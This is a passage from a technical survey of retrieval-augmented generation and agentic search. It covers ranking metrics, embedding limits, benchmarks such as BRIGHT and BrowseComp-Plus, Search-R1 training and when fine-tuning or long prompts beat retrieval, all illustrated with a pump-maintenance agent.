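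Most systems now place the passages one after another in a single prompt. This works with any model and lets it combine facts from several passages, but the prompt keeps only the order of the passages, not their weights. The model has to infer that the first passage deserves more trust than the second.

Retrieving too few passages may leave the right one out of the prompt, but each additional passage may be a distractor that misleads the model. Models also tend to overlook material in the middle of a long context. Some systems therefore summarise the passages or prune sentences that seem irrelevant, though pruning may remove a sentence the model needs.

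### Measuring a ranking

Two measures appear in most retrieval research. Recall@*k* is the share of the relevant passages that appear among the first *k* results:

$$\text{recall@}k=\frac{\text{relevant passages in the top }k}{\text{all relevant passages}}$$

If a question has four relevant passages and the top ten results include three of them, recall@10 is 75%. Their position within the ten doesn't affect the score. Recall@10 therefore suits the first stage of a search, since a reranker can reorder the results but cannot add missing passages.

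Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) takes the order into account. *DecisionRank* (2026) gives the usual definition for the first ten results:

$$\text{nDCG@}10=\frac{1}{\text{IDCG@}10}\sum_{r=1}^{10}\frac{g_r}{\log_2(r+1)}$$

The gain *g<sub>r</sub>* is the relevance of the passage at rank *r*, or zero if that passage is irrelevant. The logarithm discounts lower ranks. IDCG@10 is the same sum for the best possible ranking, so a perfect ranking scores 1, or 100 on the scale most papers use. If only one passage is relevant, the ranking scores 100 when that passage is first, 63 when it is second, 50 when it is third and 29 when it is tenth. A system that inserts only the top three passages into the prompt gets no benefit from a relevant passage at rank ten, which is one reason a better nDCG does not guarantee better answers.

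### What a single vector cannot represent

Weller and colleagues asked how many different sets of results an embedding index can return. Imagine a corpus of *n* documents in which any group of *k* documents might be the right answer to some query. Suppose also that every relevant document has to outscore every irrelevant one by a margin of at least 2γ, so that small errors don't upset the ranking. If all the vectors have length one, the number of dimensions must satisfy:

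$$d\;\ge\;\frac{\ln\binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1+1/\gamma)}$$

An index with a fixed number of dimensions can cleanly separate only a limited number of document groups. If a corpus has more possible groups than that, there are some that no query will retrieve. The proof is geometric. Two queries with different right answers need vectors at least a fixed distance, 2γ, apart, and only a limited number of points on a sphere in *d* dimensions can be that far from one another.

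With γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider typical, embeddings need at least 12 dimensions for a million documents and groups of two. For groups of a thousand, they need at least 3,296, close to the 4,096 of the largest embeddings used in research. For the manual's 900 passages and groups of three, the minimum is 8, so the theorem is no obstacle there.

In practice, retrieval can need far more dimensions than the theorem's minimum. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly, without any text or language model to constrain them, they needed 19 dimensions to retrieve every pair from 100 documents, whereas the theorem requires only 4. However, the theorem's minimum depends largely on the margin. According to an appendix to the paper, about 2*k* dimensions are enough for any number of documents if there is no margin and the numbers in the vectors have unlimited precision.

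To test real models, the same researchers built LIMIT, a set of 50,000 short documents describing people and their tastes, with 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes X?" Each question has two correct documents, drawn from a group of 46, and the questions cover nearly every possible pair in that group. A small version of LIMIT contains only those 46 documents. The table gives the percentage of correct documents found.

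| Retriever | Full LIMIT, recall@100 | Small LIMIT, recall@2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding | 4.8 | 19.0 |
| Gemini Embedding | 10.0 | 33.7 |
| Promptriever | 18.9 | 54.3 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (multi-vector) | 54.8 | 83.5 |
| BM25 | 93.6 | 97.8 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, answered all 1,000 questions correctly when given the 46 documents at once. The test's design favors BM25 because the questions and documents use the same words for the same things. When the researchers replaced the items in the small version with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89% and Qwen3's by 39%.

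The theorem does not explain these failures. Weller and colleagues found that 12 dimensions are enough for the small version, and the models in the table that failed on it have thousands.

In October 2026, Wikum and colleagues kept the stored document vectors fixed and used the correct answers to calculate the best possible vector for each query. On nearly all of 20 datasets, drawn from LIMIT and two other benchmarks, these ideal vectors retrieved more than 95% of the relevant documents. The query vectors that embedding models produced rarely retrieved 50%. So the stored vectors usually make it possible to find the right documents, but the model fails to turn the question into a vector that retrieves them.

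Training on similar questions did not fix this. Qwen3-Embedding-4B learned 700 of the LIMIT questions perfectly but found only 6.8% of the correct documents for the other 300, even though all of those documents had appeared in training. A multi-vector model with the same training found 99.8%. Wikum and colleagues caution that a better training method might improve single-vector models more, and that some of their datasets had fewer than a hundred training questions. They also constructed an artificial task in which a small network could produce perfect query vectors, but a broad class of learning methods would take exponentially long to find that network. This result applies to methods that use only averages over the training data, and a method that examines individual examples solves the task quickly.

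Multi-vector methods do have a provable advantage. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal et al., 2026) describes collections of queries and documents for which single vectors must grow exponentially to rank everything correctly, while multi-vector embeddings grow only polynomially. The practical remedies are much the same whether the trouble lies in the number of dimensions or in training: keeping a word index alongside the embeddings, using several vectors per passage if storage allows, and having a stronger model rerank the candidates.

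### Questions that need reasoning

Any reader can spot the relevant document in LIMIT, but in *BRIGHT*, by Su, Yen and colleagues, recognising it takes some thought. Its 1,385 real questions come from sources such as the StackExchange forums, programming exercises and mathematics competitions. For a forum question, the relevant documents are web pages that good answers link to, which may share hardly any words with the question. An embedding model that scored 59.0 on a popular leaderboard scored 18.3 on *BRIGHT*.

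A similar problem arises with the pump manual. A technician who reports that the seal runs hot for an hour after every filter change may need the page on air trapped in the flush line, even though that page doesn't mention heat or filters.

One remedy is to reason before searching. The scores below are nDCG@10 averaged over BRIGHT's 12 subsets. They come from Su and colleagues' leaderboard and two 2026 papers, *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* and *Learning When to Think*. The test procedures differ somewhat, so small differences in score mean little.

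| Retriever | Query | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Original question | 14.5 |
| BM25 | GPT-4's reasoning about the question | 27.0 |
| DIVER-Retriever | Original question | 28.9 |
| DIVER-Retriever | Question expanded by GPT-4 | 32.1 |
| AURA | Reasoning by the retriever itself | 34.7 |

GPT-4's reasoning nearly doubled BM25's score, probably because it added the technical terms that the documents use. DIVER-Retriever gained much less from GPT-4's reasoning, because its developers had already trained it for this kind of question.

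Reranking is riskier. On Su and colleagues' leaderboard, the score fell from 14.5 to 13.1 when the small model MiniLM reordered BM25's top 10 results, and to 8.3 when it reordered the top 100. Reranking with GPT-4 raised the score to about 17 in both cases. A reranker that favours passages on the same topic as the question will push down a useful passage that looks unrelated, and the more candidates it reorders, the more unhelpful passages on that topic it can move up.

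BRIGHT's labels have flaws, too. *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT* (2025) found duplicate documents, empty passages and missing relevance labels. For *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026), experts re-examined the forum questions and found that a considerable share of the passages labeled relevant were only weakly related to them. The experts discarded passages that gave no clear evidence, searched for better ones, and grouped the results by the part of the answer they support. Each question had nearly four such parts on average.

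Zhao and colleagues then gave agents different retrievers and left everything else unchanged. BM25 did poorly when it searched only with the original question, but it became competitive once an agent could read the first results and search again. The agent's follow-up queries were more specific and closer to the documents' vocabulary, which BM25 depends on.

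## How does an agent decide when and where to search?

In agentic retrieval, the model makes the decisions about searching that the designer of a fixed pipeline makes in advance.

### The loop

Suppose the technician asks: "Pump 7 has stopped with fault code E-4107. What should I do, and do we have the parts?" An agent might work through the question like this:

1. **Notice a need.** The model doesn't recognise the code and has no stock figures.
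2. **Choose a source.** It could search the service manual, the stockroom database or the web. It picks the manual, the likeliest place for a fault code.
3. **Write a query.** It searches for "E-4107" rather than the technician's whole message.
4. **Read the results.** The entry on page 212 tells the technician to clean the strainer, and gives a reference to its part number in Appendix C.
5. **Search again, act or stop.** The agent looks up Appendix C, then queries the stockroom database for the part number. It finds one strainer in stock, reserves it and answers.

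The part number wasn't in the question, so the first query could not have included it.

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe an agent as a language model plus a harness, the code that builds the prompts, executes the tool calls and repeats the loop. Liu and Zhu write one step of the loop as

$$(\tau_t,a_t)\sim\pi_\theta(\,\cdot\mid h_t)$$

Here π<sub>θ</sub> is the model, τ<sub>t</sub> is the reasoning it writes at step *t*, and *a<sub>t</sub>* is its action, either a tool call or a final answer. The history *h<sub>t</sub>* contains the question and all earlier reasoning, actions and results, so a useless result from the second search is still in the context at the twentieth.

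A pipeline has no equivalent of steps 1 and 2. A loop also needs a rule for deciding whether to search again, and Tang and colleagues point out that this rule can end the search one round too early.

### Prompts, triggers and routers

The simplest way to control the loop is to describe the tools in the prompt and tell the model to alternate between reasoning and tool calls. This pattern is called ReAct, short for "reason and act". Weber found it in the coding agents of four major providers. Search-o1 applies the idea to models that reason at length before answering. The model can pause its reasoning to search, and a separate step condenses the retrieved documents before the reasoning resumes.

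Prompting requires no training, but the model must already be good at searching. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested Search-o1 with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on seven sets of factual questions. It averaged 20.6%, compared with 30.4% for the same model with ordinary single-search RAG. Search-o1 scored higher on Bamboogle, where questions require combining several facts, by 29.6% to 20.8%.

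In FLARE, the model writes its answer one sentence at a time, and the system retrieves documents when the model's confidence in the next sentence is low. The system therefore doesn't search when the model is confident but wrong.

Self-RAG trains a model to write special tokens among its ordinary words. Some start a search, and others record the model's grades for the retrieved passages and its own answer. The model can therefore reject the entry for E-4170 after retrieving it, which isn't possible with a trigger that only starts searches.

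Adaptive-RAG leaves the decision to a separate classifier, trained to judge how complex a question is. It sends each question down one of three routes:

- The model answers directly ("What does a strainer do?").
- The system searches once ("What does E-4107 mean?").
- The system searches over several rounds ("Do we have the part that E-4107 calls for?").

The third route is by far the slowest because every round takes another search and another run of the model. The router saves time by reserving this route for questions that need it, but it chooses a route from the question alone. If it sends a question about a simple-looking code to the single-search route, and the manual's entry for that code depends on a table elsewhere, the agent won't go on to look up the table.

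### How Search-R1 learns to search

Jin and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. An attempt by Search-R1 goes as follows:

1. The model receives a question with instructions to reason first, search whenever it lacks knowledge, and mark its queries and final answer.
2. It writes until it completes a query, completes an answer or ends its output.
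3. If it wrote a query, the program runs the search, inserts the top three passages into the text between markers, and lets the model continue.
4. If it wrote an answer, the attempt ends. If it wrote neither, the program inserts a sentence saying that the action was incorrect and that the model should rethink.
5. The attempt also ends if the model uses up a fixed number of actions.
6. The program compares the final answer with the expected one. The reward is 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else.

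There is no reward for a well-chosen query or for sensible reasoning. Training looks for parameters θ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where *x* is the question, *y* is the whole attempt and *r* is the reward. The second term is a penalty that grows as the model's behaviour moves away from that of a reference model, and β sets its strength.

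The default training algorithm, PPO, turns this into an adjustment for each token. It maximises the average, over many attempts, of

$$\frac{1}{\sum_t I_t}\sum_t I_t\,\min\!\big(\rho_tA_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

The advantage *A<sub>t</sub>* estimates how much better the attempt turned out than expected. Training raises the token's probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if negative. The ratio ρ<sub>t</sub> is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model made the attempt. Clipping stops the formula from rewarding large changes. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage by more than 20% in one update brings no further benefit.

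The mask *I<sub>t</sub>* is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for tokens that came from the search engine. Without it, a correct answer would lead training to raise the probability of every word in the retrieved passages. Three passages can be far longer than the search query, so much of the update would teach the model to reproduce Wikipedia text rather than to search. Masking raised the average score from 34.3% to 43.1%.

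This explanation may be incomplete, because masking the "retrieved" text still improved results in *SSRL* (2025), where a model generates that text itself in place of a search engine.

The 43.1% score compares with 30.4% for ordinary RAG and 27.6% for the same model after reinforcement learning without search. Training used questions from only two of the seven sets, but scores improved on the other five as well. The model also searched more often as training went on, although it was not directly rewarded for searching.

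### Searching files and loading skills

An agent can also search a folder of documents directly with shell commands, the typed instructions programmers use to control a computer. The most useful is `grep`, which prints every line that contains a given string. In the plant's folder of manuals, an agent could:

1. list every line containing "E-4107", with its file name and line number;
2. print the twenty lines after the match on page 212;
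3. search the parts lists for the strainer's number.

The agent can also chain commands, using one to filter the output of another so that only lines mentioning both "seal" and "strainer" remain. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, call this direct corpus interaction. It needs no embeddings or index, so edits to a file are searchable immediately. But the agent has to supply synonyms itself, for example by trying "flush pressure" after "water" finds nothing.

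A skill supplies a procedure through files, usually a folder containing a page of instructions and sometimes reference documents and small programs. At first the agent sees only the skill's name and a short description. If the description fits the task, the agent reads the full instructions, and it opens the other files only when the instructions call for them. Loading fifty skills of 3,000 tokens each at the start would take up 150,000 tokens, while fifty descriptions of 50 tokens each take up 2,500.

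A skill with the description "use whenever a pump has to be taken out of service" could lead the agent to the plant's sign-off rules even though the technician's message doesn't mention them. Everything depends on that description, since the agent may never open a skill whose description is vague. (Whether skills improve results in practice is a matter for a later section.)

Both methods suit coding agents, which already have a shell and can read files. Code is full of exact names and error messages, which `grep` finds easily. The agent also keeps changing the files as it works, so an index built beforehand could soon be out of date. When a skill includes a program, a coding agent can run it.

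### BrowseComp-Plus

When an agent that searches the live web gives a wrong answer, it is hard to tell whether the model or the search engine caused the error, and the web may have changed by the time anyone repeats the test. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) addresses these problems by giving every agent the same fixed corpus, so researchers can change either the retriever or the agent while keeping the other the same.

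The questions come from BrowseComp, an OpenAI test of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) gives an example that asks for a 1990s television series based on three facts about its actors: one was born in Tennessee, one was a Caribbean immigrant, and one had a father who worked in law enforcement for over thirty years.

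To build the corpus, Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and had it find web pages supporting every clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages and looking for better ones, after which 830 questions remained. To find distractors, the researchers had GPT-4o break each question into about seven simpler ones and collected up to 100 Google results for each. The finished corpus has 100,195 documents. On average, a question has 6.1 evidence documents, which support its clues, and 2.9 of these are gold documents, which contain the answer.

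The table shows the accuracy of the same agents with BM25 and with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an embedding model.

| Agent | BM25 (%) | Embeddings (%) | Searches per question, with embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 | 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| Search-R1 (32B) | 3.9 | 10.4 | 1.7 |

Every agent performed better with the stronger retriever and also searched slightly less. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly when given all the evidence documents, so nearly all its errors when searching came from failing to find those documents. Search-R1 was trained on questions that need only one or two searches, and it evidently kept searching that little after training.

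The agent also found more of the evidence by searching repeatedly than a single search did. When Chen and colleagues searched once with the full question, BM25's top 100 results contained 4.7% of the evidence documents. GPT-5 ran about 23 searches on the same BM25 index, with five results each (roughly 116 in total), and found 61.7%. With embeddings instead of BM25, the figures were 47.7% and 79.0%.

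Li and colleagues used the benchmark to compare file search through shell commands with the embedding retriever. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 69.0% with the retriever and 80.0% with shell commands, which also reduced the cost of the whole test from $1,440 to $1,016. Better retrieval explains little of the higher score, because on 142 of the 176 questions that only the shell agent got right, the embedding agent had already retrieved at least one gold document.

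One possible reason is that an agent in the standard setup sees only the first 512 tokens of each document, while the shell agent could look anywhere in the file. Chen and colleagues found that just letting GPT-4.1 open full documents raised its score from 35.4% to 43.6%. So at least part of the shell agent's advantage may come from reading more of each document, which a conventional search tool could also allow.

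File search works poorly on large collections. When Li and colleagues doubled the corpus to 200,000 documents, accuracy on a sample of 100 questions fell by 13.6 points and the average number of tool calls rose from 38.5 to 86.9. With 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%. File search would probably work for one plant's manuals but might not for a large company's archive.

The newest results come from *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, November 2026), which tested GPT-5.4 with three harnesses that all searched the same index of passages. The paper's own harness, also called CORE, ranks long passages but shows the agent only the most relevant snippet of each. The agent can ask for the text around a snippet, and CORE replaces snippets it has already shown with a short reference.

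| Harness | BrowseComp-Plus, 100,000 documents (%) | Wikipedia version, 6 million (%) | ClimbMix version, 553 million (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 84.7 | 30.2 | 50.9 |
| OpenResearcher | 91.5 | 42.7 | 56.1 |
| CORE | 94.9 | 51.3 | 68.4 |

A score of 94.9% on the original benchmark leaves little room to distinguish the best agents. The larger versions leave more room, but the scores in their columns aren't comparable with one another because each version uses different questions. The ClimbMix version has only 57 questions, and its corpus, a huge general collection of web pages, often repeats the same fact in many documents.

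Vuong and colleagues also tested how much CORE's components contribute, using a smaller model trained for this kind of research. The same model scored 4.6% without any tools, 62.6% with plain embedding search, 70.8% when the search also reranked passages and returned snippets, and 80.1% with the full harness.

### When to stop

Another search is worthwhile if its expected benefit exceeds its cost. Let *p<sub>t</sub>* be the probability that the agent's current answer is right, *V* the value of a right answer over a wrong one, and *c* the cost of a search, including the time someone spends waiting. The agent should then search again if

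$$V\,\big(\mathbb{E}[p_{t+1}]-p_t\big)>c$$

Suppose a right answer saves the plant $500 and a search costs $2, mostly in the technician's time. If the agent is 55% sure what E-4107 means and expects the manual to raise that to 95%, the search is worth $200. Once it has read page 212 and is 98% sure, a second source that might add 0.1 percentage points is worth only 50 cents, less than the cost of the search, so it should stop.

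An agent that follows this rule looks only one search ahead, so it can stop too soon. Looking up the part number in Appendix C doesn't by itself help answer whether the part is in stock. The lookup is useful only for the database query that follows, so an agent has to consider sequences of searches.

The agent also needs a good estimate of *p<sub>t</sub>*. Chen and colleagues asked each agent how confident it was and measured calibration error, roughly the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. With the embedding retriever, the error was 9% for GPT-5 and 55% for GPT-4.1. An agent as badly calibrated as GPT-4.1 may stop after nine searches because it wrongly believes it has the answer.

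Agents also often search for too long. Liu and Zhu tested six agents with the same retriever on BrowseComp-Plus, and between 77.5% and 93.6% of each agent's searches found no new evidence document. The most accurate agent, GLM 5.1, scored 74.1% with a median of 14 searches, while the least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, scored 38.0% with a median of 33.

It would be a mistake to conclude that searching less makes an agent better. Attempts that ended in a wrong answer were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as successful ones, but Liu and Zhu think this is largely because an agent that hasn't found the answer has reason to keep looking. Within a single model, more effort can help a great deal. Chen and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20B from low to high, and its searches per question went from about 2 to 24 while its accuracy rose from 13.4 to 34.6%. (Some of that gain presumably came from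 the extra reasoning rather than the searches.)

A cap on searches should preserve most correct answers, because agents tend to find useful evidence early. Liu and Zhu estimate that stopping every agent after 20 searches would have kept 86 to 92% of its correct answers, assuming that an agent forced to stop would have given the same answer. A cap also leaves more room in the context window. Search snippets filled 66 to 85% of it, and one agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, ended 38% of its attempts without an answer, mostly because it had run out of room.

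The number of searches is a crude signal for when to stop. If an agent has found good evidence and the last few searches added nothing, it should probably answer. If it has found nothing relevant after ten searches, it needs to look somewhere else, because stopping would save searches but leave the question unanswered.

### Working out which search helped

An agent could learn from experience when to stop searching, but a reward based only on the final answer gives it very little to learn from. Suppose the maintenance agent makes four searches. The first finds page 212, the second looks up E-4170 by mistake, the third repeats the first, and the fourth finds the strainer in the stockroom. The answer is correct, so the reward is 1, but it would also have been 1 without the second and third searches.

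The consequence is easiest to see in GRPO, another algorithm that Jin and colleagues tested. The model attempts the same question several times, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If two of five attempts succeed, the average is 0.4, so each successful attempt is 0.6 above it. Every token the model wrote in a successful attempt gets the same credit (some versions rescale the number), including the mistaken query and the repeated one. In an attempt that finds page 212 and then misreads it, the excellent first query is penalized as much as the misreading.

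Over many attempts, useful searches will appear more often in successful attempts, so training can slowly identify them. PPO is meant to speed this up by estimating the chance of success at each point in an attempt, but it has to learn those estimates from the same final rewards. To measure directly whether one search mattered, a developer would have to repeat the attempt several times without it, and do the same for every other search.

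A small penalty for each search would discourage unnecessary searches, but it would penalize the first query as much as the third. Tang and colleagues describe methods that reward individual steps instead. IGPO, for example, rewards each turn for the information it adds. One can measure this by how much the search results raise the probability of the correct answer, but doing so requires knowing that answer during training. The measure can also undervalue a search that rules out a plausible but wrong explanation, if the right one doesn't become more probable until later.

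So far, the published gains on BrowseComp-Plus are small. *CAFE* (2026) adds learned feedback on the whole attempt, which raised a 7-billion-parameter model's exact-match score to 7.7%, compared with 6.8% for GRPO. *MetaRAG* (2026) trains a model of the same size to match its searching to its own estimate of whether it needs more evidence. The model reached 3.5% accuracy with BM25, against 2.7% for an earlier method. GPT-5 scored 55.9% when prompted to search with BM25.

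## When is retrieval better than further training or a longer prompt?

Instead of using retrieval, a plant that wants its maintenance agent to know the pump manuals can train the model further on them (fine-tuning) or paste them all into the prompt. Retrieval is usually the best choice when the documents change often, when people need to check the source, or when some users aren't allowed to see every document. If the collection is small, pasting it all into the prompt can give more accurate answers than retrieval. Fine-tuning is a weak way to add facts, but it can teach a model to use documents better.

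| | Retrieval | Fine-tuning | Whole corpus in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | A few thousand extra tokens per search | A training run for every update | The entire corpus as input for every question |
| Updating a page | Re-index that page | Train again | Replace the page in the prompt |
| Citing a source | Each passage can carry its page number | The model has no passage to point to | Possible if the text includes page numbers |
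| Restricting access | Filter out documents the user may not see | Train a separate model for each group | Build a separate prompt for each group |

Fine-tuning requires access to the model's parameters, which developers often don't give, as Tang and colleagues point out. Even with access, fine-tuning costs more as the amount of text grows, and it can damage abilities the model already had. Updates are probably the bigger problem for a plant. If the manufacturer corrects page 212, a retrieval system only has to re-index that page, while a fine-tuned model needs another training run and may still reproduce the old instruction. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* adds that a fact stored in the parameters is hard to trace back to its source.

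Retrieval also helps when users have different access rights. Suppose the plant's files include supplier contracts that only managers may read. When a technician asks a question, the retriever can exclude the contracts before it ranks the documents. A model trained on the contracts might reveal a price to anyone who asked.

### What fine-tuning does with new facts

Continued pretraining is a kind of fine-tuning that trains the model to predict the next token of raw text, as in its original training. Supervised fine-tuning, another kind, trains it on example questions with their answers.

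*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) compared continued pretraining with retrieval on three open 7-billion-parameter models. The test used 910 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4 wrote from Wikipedia passages about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the models' training data ended. Guessing would score 25%. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

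| Model | Original | Original with retrieval | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned on ten paraphrases | Paraphrases and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 87.5 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3 | 58.5 | 21.9 | 39.2 | 52.0 |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6 | 87.6 | 51.1 | 56.6 | 82.6 |

Fine-tuning on the passages helped two of the models slightly and lowered Llama 2's score below chance. Training on ten paraphrases of each passage worked better, and accuracy rose steadily with the number of paraphrases. This fits the evidence that a model has to be trained on a fact many times to learn it. Retrieval still did far better, and it worked best with models that had not been fine-tuned, possibly because fine-tuning damaged the ability to use a passage.

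This test suited retrieval because the corpus contained a passage with the answer to every question. Ovadia and colleagues also tested five academic subjects, and the models had probably already read much of that material. Retrieval beat fine-tuning in 28 of 30 comparisons, but usually by a smaller margin. Mistral's anatomy score, for example, rose from 55.6% to 68.1% with retrieval and to 57.0% with fine-tuning. This difference is somewhat inflated because each retrieval score uses the number of passages, from one to five, that worked best on that test.

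Learning new facts can also make a model less reliable about old ones. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked Google's PaLM 2-S each of a large set of factual questions many times. They labelled a fact "unknown" if the model never answered correctly. Then they fine-tuned copies of the model on question-answer pairs, varying the share of unknown facts but not the total number of pairs, and tested each copy on other questions.

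The copies learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and as they did learn them, their test accuracy fell. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the results:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} \approx 36.9 + 7.3K - 8.3U$$

Here *K* is the share of the training set that consists of known facts the model now answers correctly, and *U* is the corresponding share for unknown facts. If half the training pairs are known and half unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6% when the model has learned only the known half, and 36.4% when it has learned both halves.

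Training only on unknown facts did much more damage. When the researchers stopped training early, the model still correctly answered 95.6% of the questions it had originally known best, but after long training it answered only 55.8%. Accuracy also fell on kinds of facts that were absent from the training pairs, which suggests that the model had learned more generally to give answers without any basis. A later paper, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), reports a related effect, in which the names in newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

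Stopping early avoids most of this harm, but the model has then learned few of the new facts, which defeats the purpose of training it on a manual. Gekhman and colleagues also tried training the model to respond "I don't know" to questions whose answers it did not already know. The model then answered fewer than 60% of the questions, but its accuracy on those stayed at 61.8% however long the training lasted. An agent could search for the answers to the questions it declined. The experiment covered only one model, so the exact numbers may not carry over to others.

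### Recent comparisons

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, using more than 10,000 questions about events in 2024. Mistral 7B scored 27.6% on its own, 32.0% after continued pretraining, 65.4% with retrieval and 81.3% after supervised fine-tuning.

The training questions came from the same 200-token passages as the test questions, although DeepSeek-R1 wrote one set and GPT-4 the other. The model had therefore probably seen many of the test answers in training, which weakens the apparent advantage of supervised fine-tuning. The result still suggests that supervised fine-tuning can teach facts when the developer knows roughly what people will ask. A plant might know what people will ask about its twenty most common faults, but not about the rest of a 300-page manual.

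Retrieval can fail to help when a task depends more on reasoning than on looking up facts. Buskila (2026), in *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, tested Gemma 3 4B, a small general model, and MedGemma 4B, a version trained further on medical material. On 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Gemma scored 46.4% and MedGemma 53.3%. Adding up to three retrieved passages made no significant difference to either score. For Gemma, the passages corrected 156 wrong answers but made 145 correct answers wrong.

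The passages were explanations from a different set of medical questions, so the information the model needed may have been missing from many of them. Buskila also suggests that a model this small may struggle to read several passages while working out a diagnosis. A larger model or a corpus that better matched the questions might well give a different result.

*HPC-LLM* (Shahin and Alsmadi, 2026) combines fine-tuning and retrieval in an assistant for supercomputer users, who need details such as how to request a particular graphics chip on a particular university's system. Shahin and Alsmadi fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 9,000 to 24,000 question-answer pairs, most of which another model had written from university documentation. Every model in their tests also received retrieved passages.

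Shahin and Alsmadi conclude that their fine-tuned model, which scored 0.831, nearly matched Qwen 2.5 14B, a larger general model that scored 0.832. TinyLlama, which has only 1.1 billion parameters, scored 0.833 in the same run, and the fine-tuned model scored lowest in both runs. The score measures similarity between texts, not whether a command works, and it is probably a poor guide to quality. Shahin and Alsmadi didn't test Llama 3.1 8B without the fine-tuning, or any model without retrieval, so their results can't show whether fine-tuning or retrieval helped.

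### Training a model to read what it retrieves

Fine-tuning complements retrieval better when it teaches the model to use documents instead of memorising them. Retrieval-augmented fine-tuning (RAFT), a method from 2024, does this by including distractors in the training examples. For the pump manual, one example might contain:

1. the question "What should I do about E-4107?";
2. page 212, mixed with distractors such as the entry for E-4170;
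3. a model answer that quotes the relevant lines of page 212 and reasons from them to the instruction.

Over many such examples, the model practices picking the useful page and ignoring the rest. Shahin and Alsmadi credit RAFT with fewer hallucinations and better answers in the field it trains for. The plant could then revise its manual without retraining the model, as long as the new pages are much like the old ones.

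RAFT also leaves the useful document out of some training examples, so the model has to learn those answers itself. Given what Gekhman and colleagues found, a designer might do better to train the model to respond "The answer isn't in the documents" in those cases, which would also give an agent a reason to search again.

### When the whole corpus fits in the prompt

A model can't use a passage that the retriever missed. Pasting the whole corpus into the prompt avoids this, but accuracy tends to fall as prompts get longer (see the next section). *Route Before Retrieve* (2026) summarises LaRA, a 2025 comparison that tested 11 models on novels, academic papers and reports. Long prompts did better on questions that required reasoning or comparison, while retrieval did better at avoiding hallucinations and declining unanswerable questions.

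Newer models seem to have made long prompts more attractive. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, asked questions that were each about one of 11 research papers, identified only by an author's surname or a few words of its title. The model received either all 11 papers or the three paragraphs that a retriever ranked highest. The table gives scores out of 100 on the answerable questions, and the retrieval scores are for the better of two ways of presenting the paragraphs.

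| Model | All 11 papers | Retrieved paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.5 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.1 | 53.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.2 | 51.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.7 | 56.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.8 | 53.9 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than older models in the same families when given the long prompt, but not consistently higher when using retrieval. The test had only 38 questions, so GPT-5's five-point advantage amounts to two questions. In a larger test of three open models, long prompts scored 7 to 24 points higher than retrieval.

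The retriever performed poorly partly because a paragraph that answers "Which dataset did Smith et al. use?" may not mention Smith. Adding each paper's title and abstract back to the retrieved paragraphs raised the scores of four of the five models. The same problem can occur with a pump manual if the page on bolt tightness doesn't name the pump.

Banerjee and colleagues also used 50 questions that each needed two to four facts from different news articles. The top ten retrieved passages included at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions, but all of them for only 19%. GPT-5 answered 60% of the questions correctly with those passages and 86% with a long prompt. The comparison favored the long prompt because it always contained the right articles plus 20 others, while the retriever had to search all 609.

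Both tests allowed only one search per question. An agent can search again once it has read the first results, and on BrowseComp-Plus that helped GPT-5 find far more of the evidence than a single search did. These results therefore favour long prompts over basic RAG, but they don't show that long prompts beat agentic retrieval. (A later section covers τ-Knowledge, a test of agents that includes a whole-corpus condition.)

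Many collections are also too large to paste into a prompt. *CorpusQA* (2026) includes collections of 4 million and 10 million tokens, several times the context window of GPT-6 Astra. Retrieval doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because a question such as "Which pump had the most seal failures last year?" may depend on hundreds of passages. If the maintenance records are in a database, the agent should probably count the failures there.

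### What each question costs

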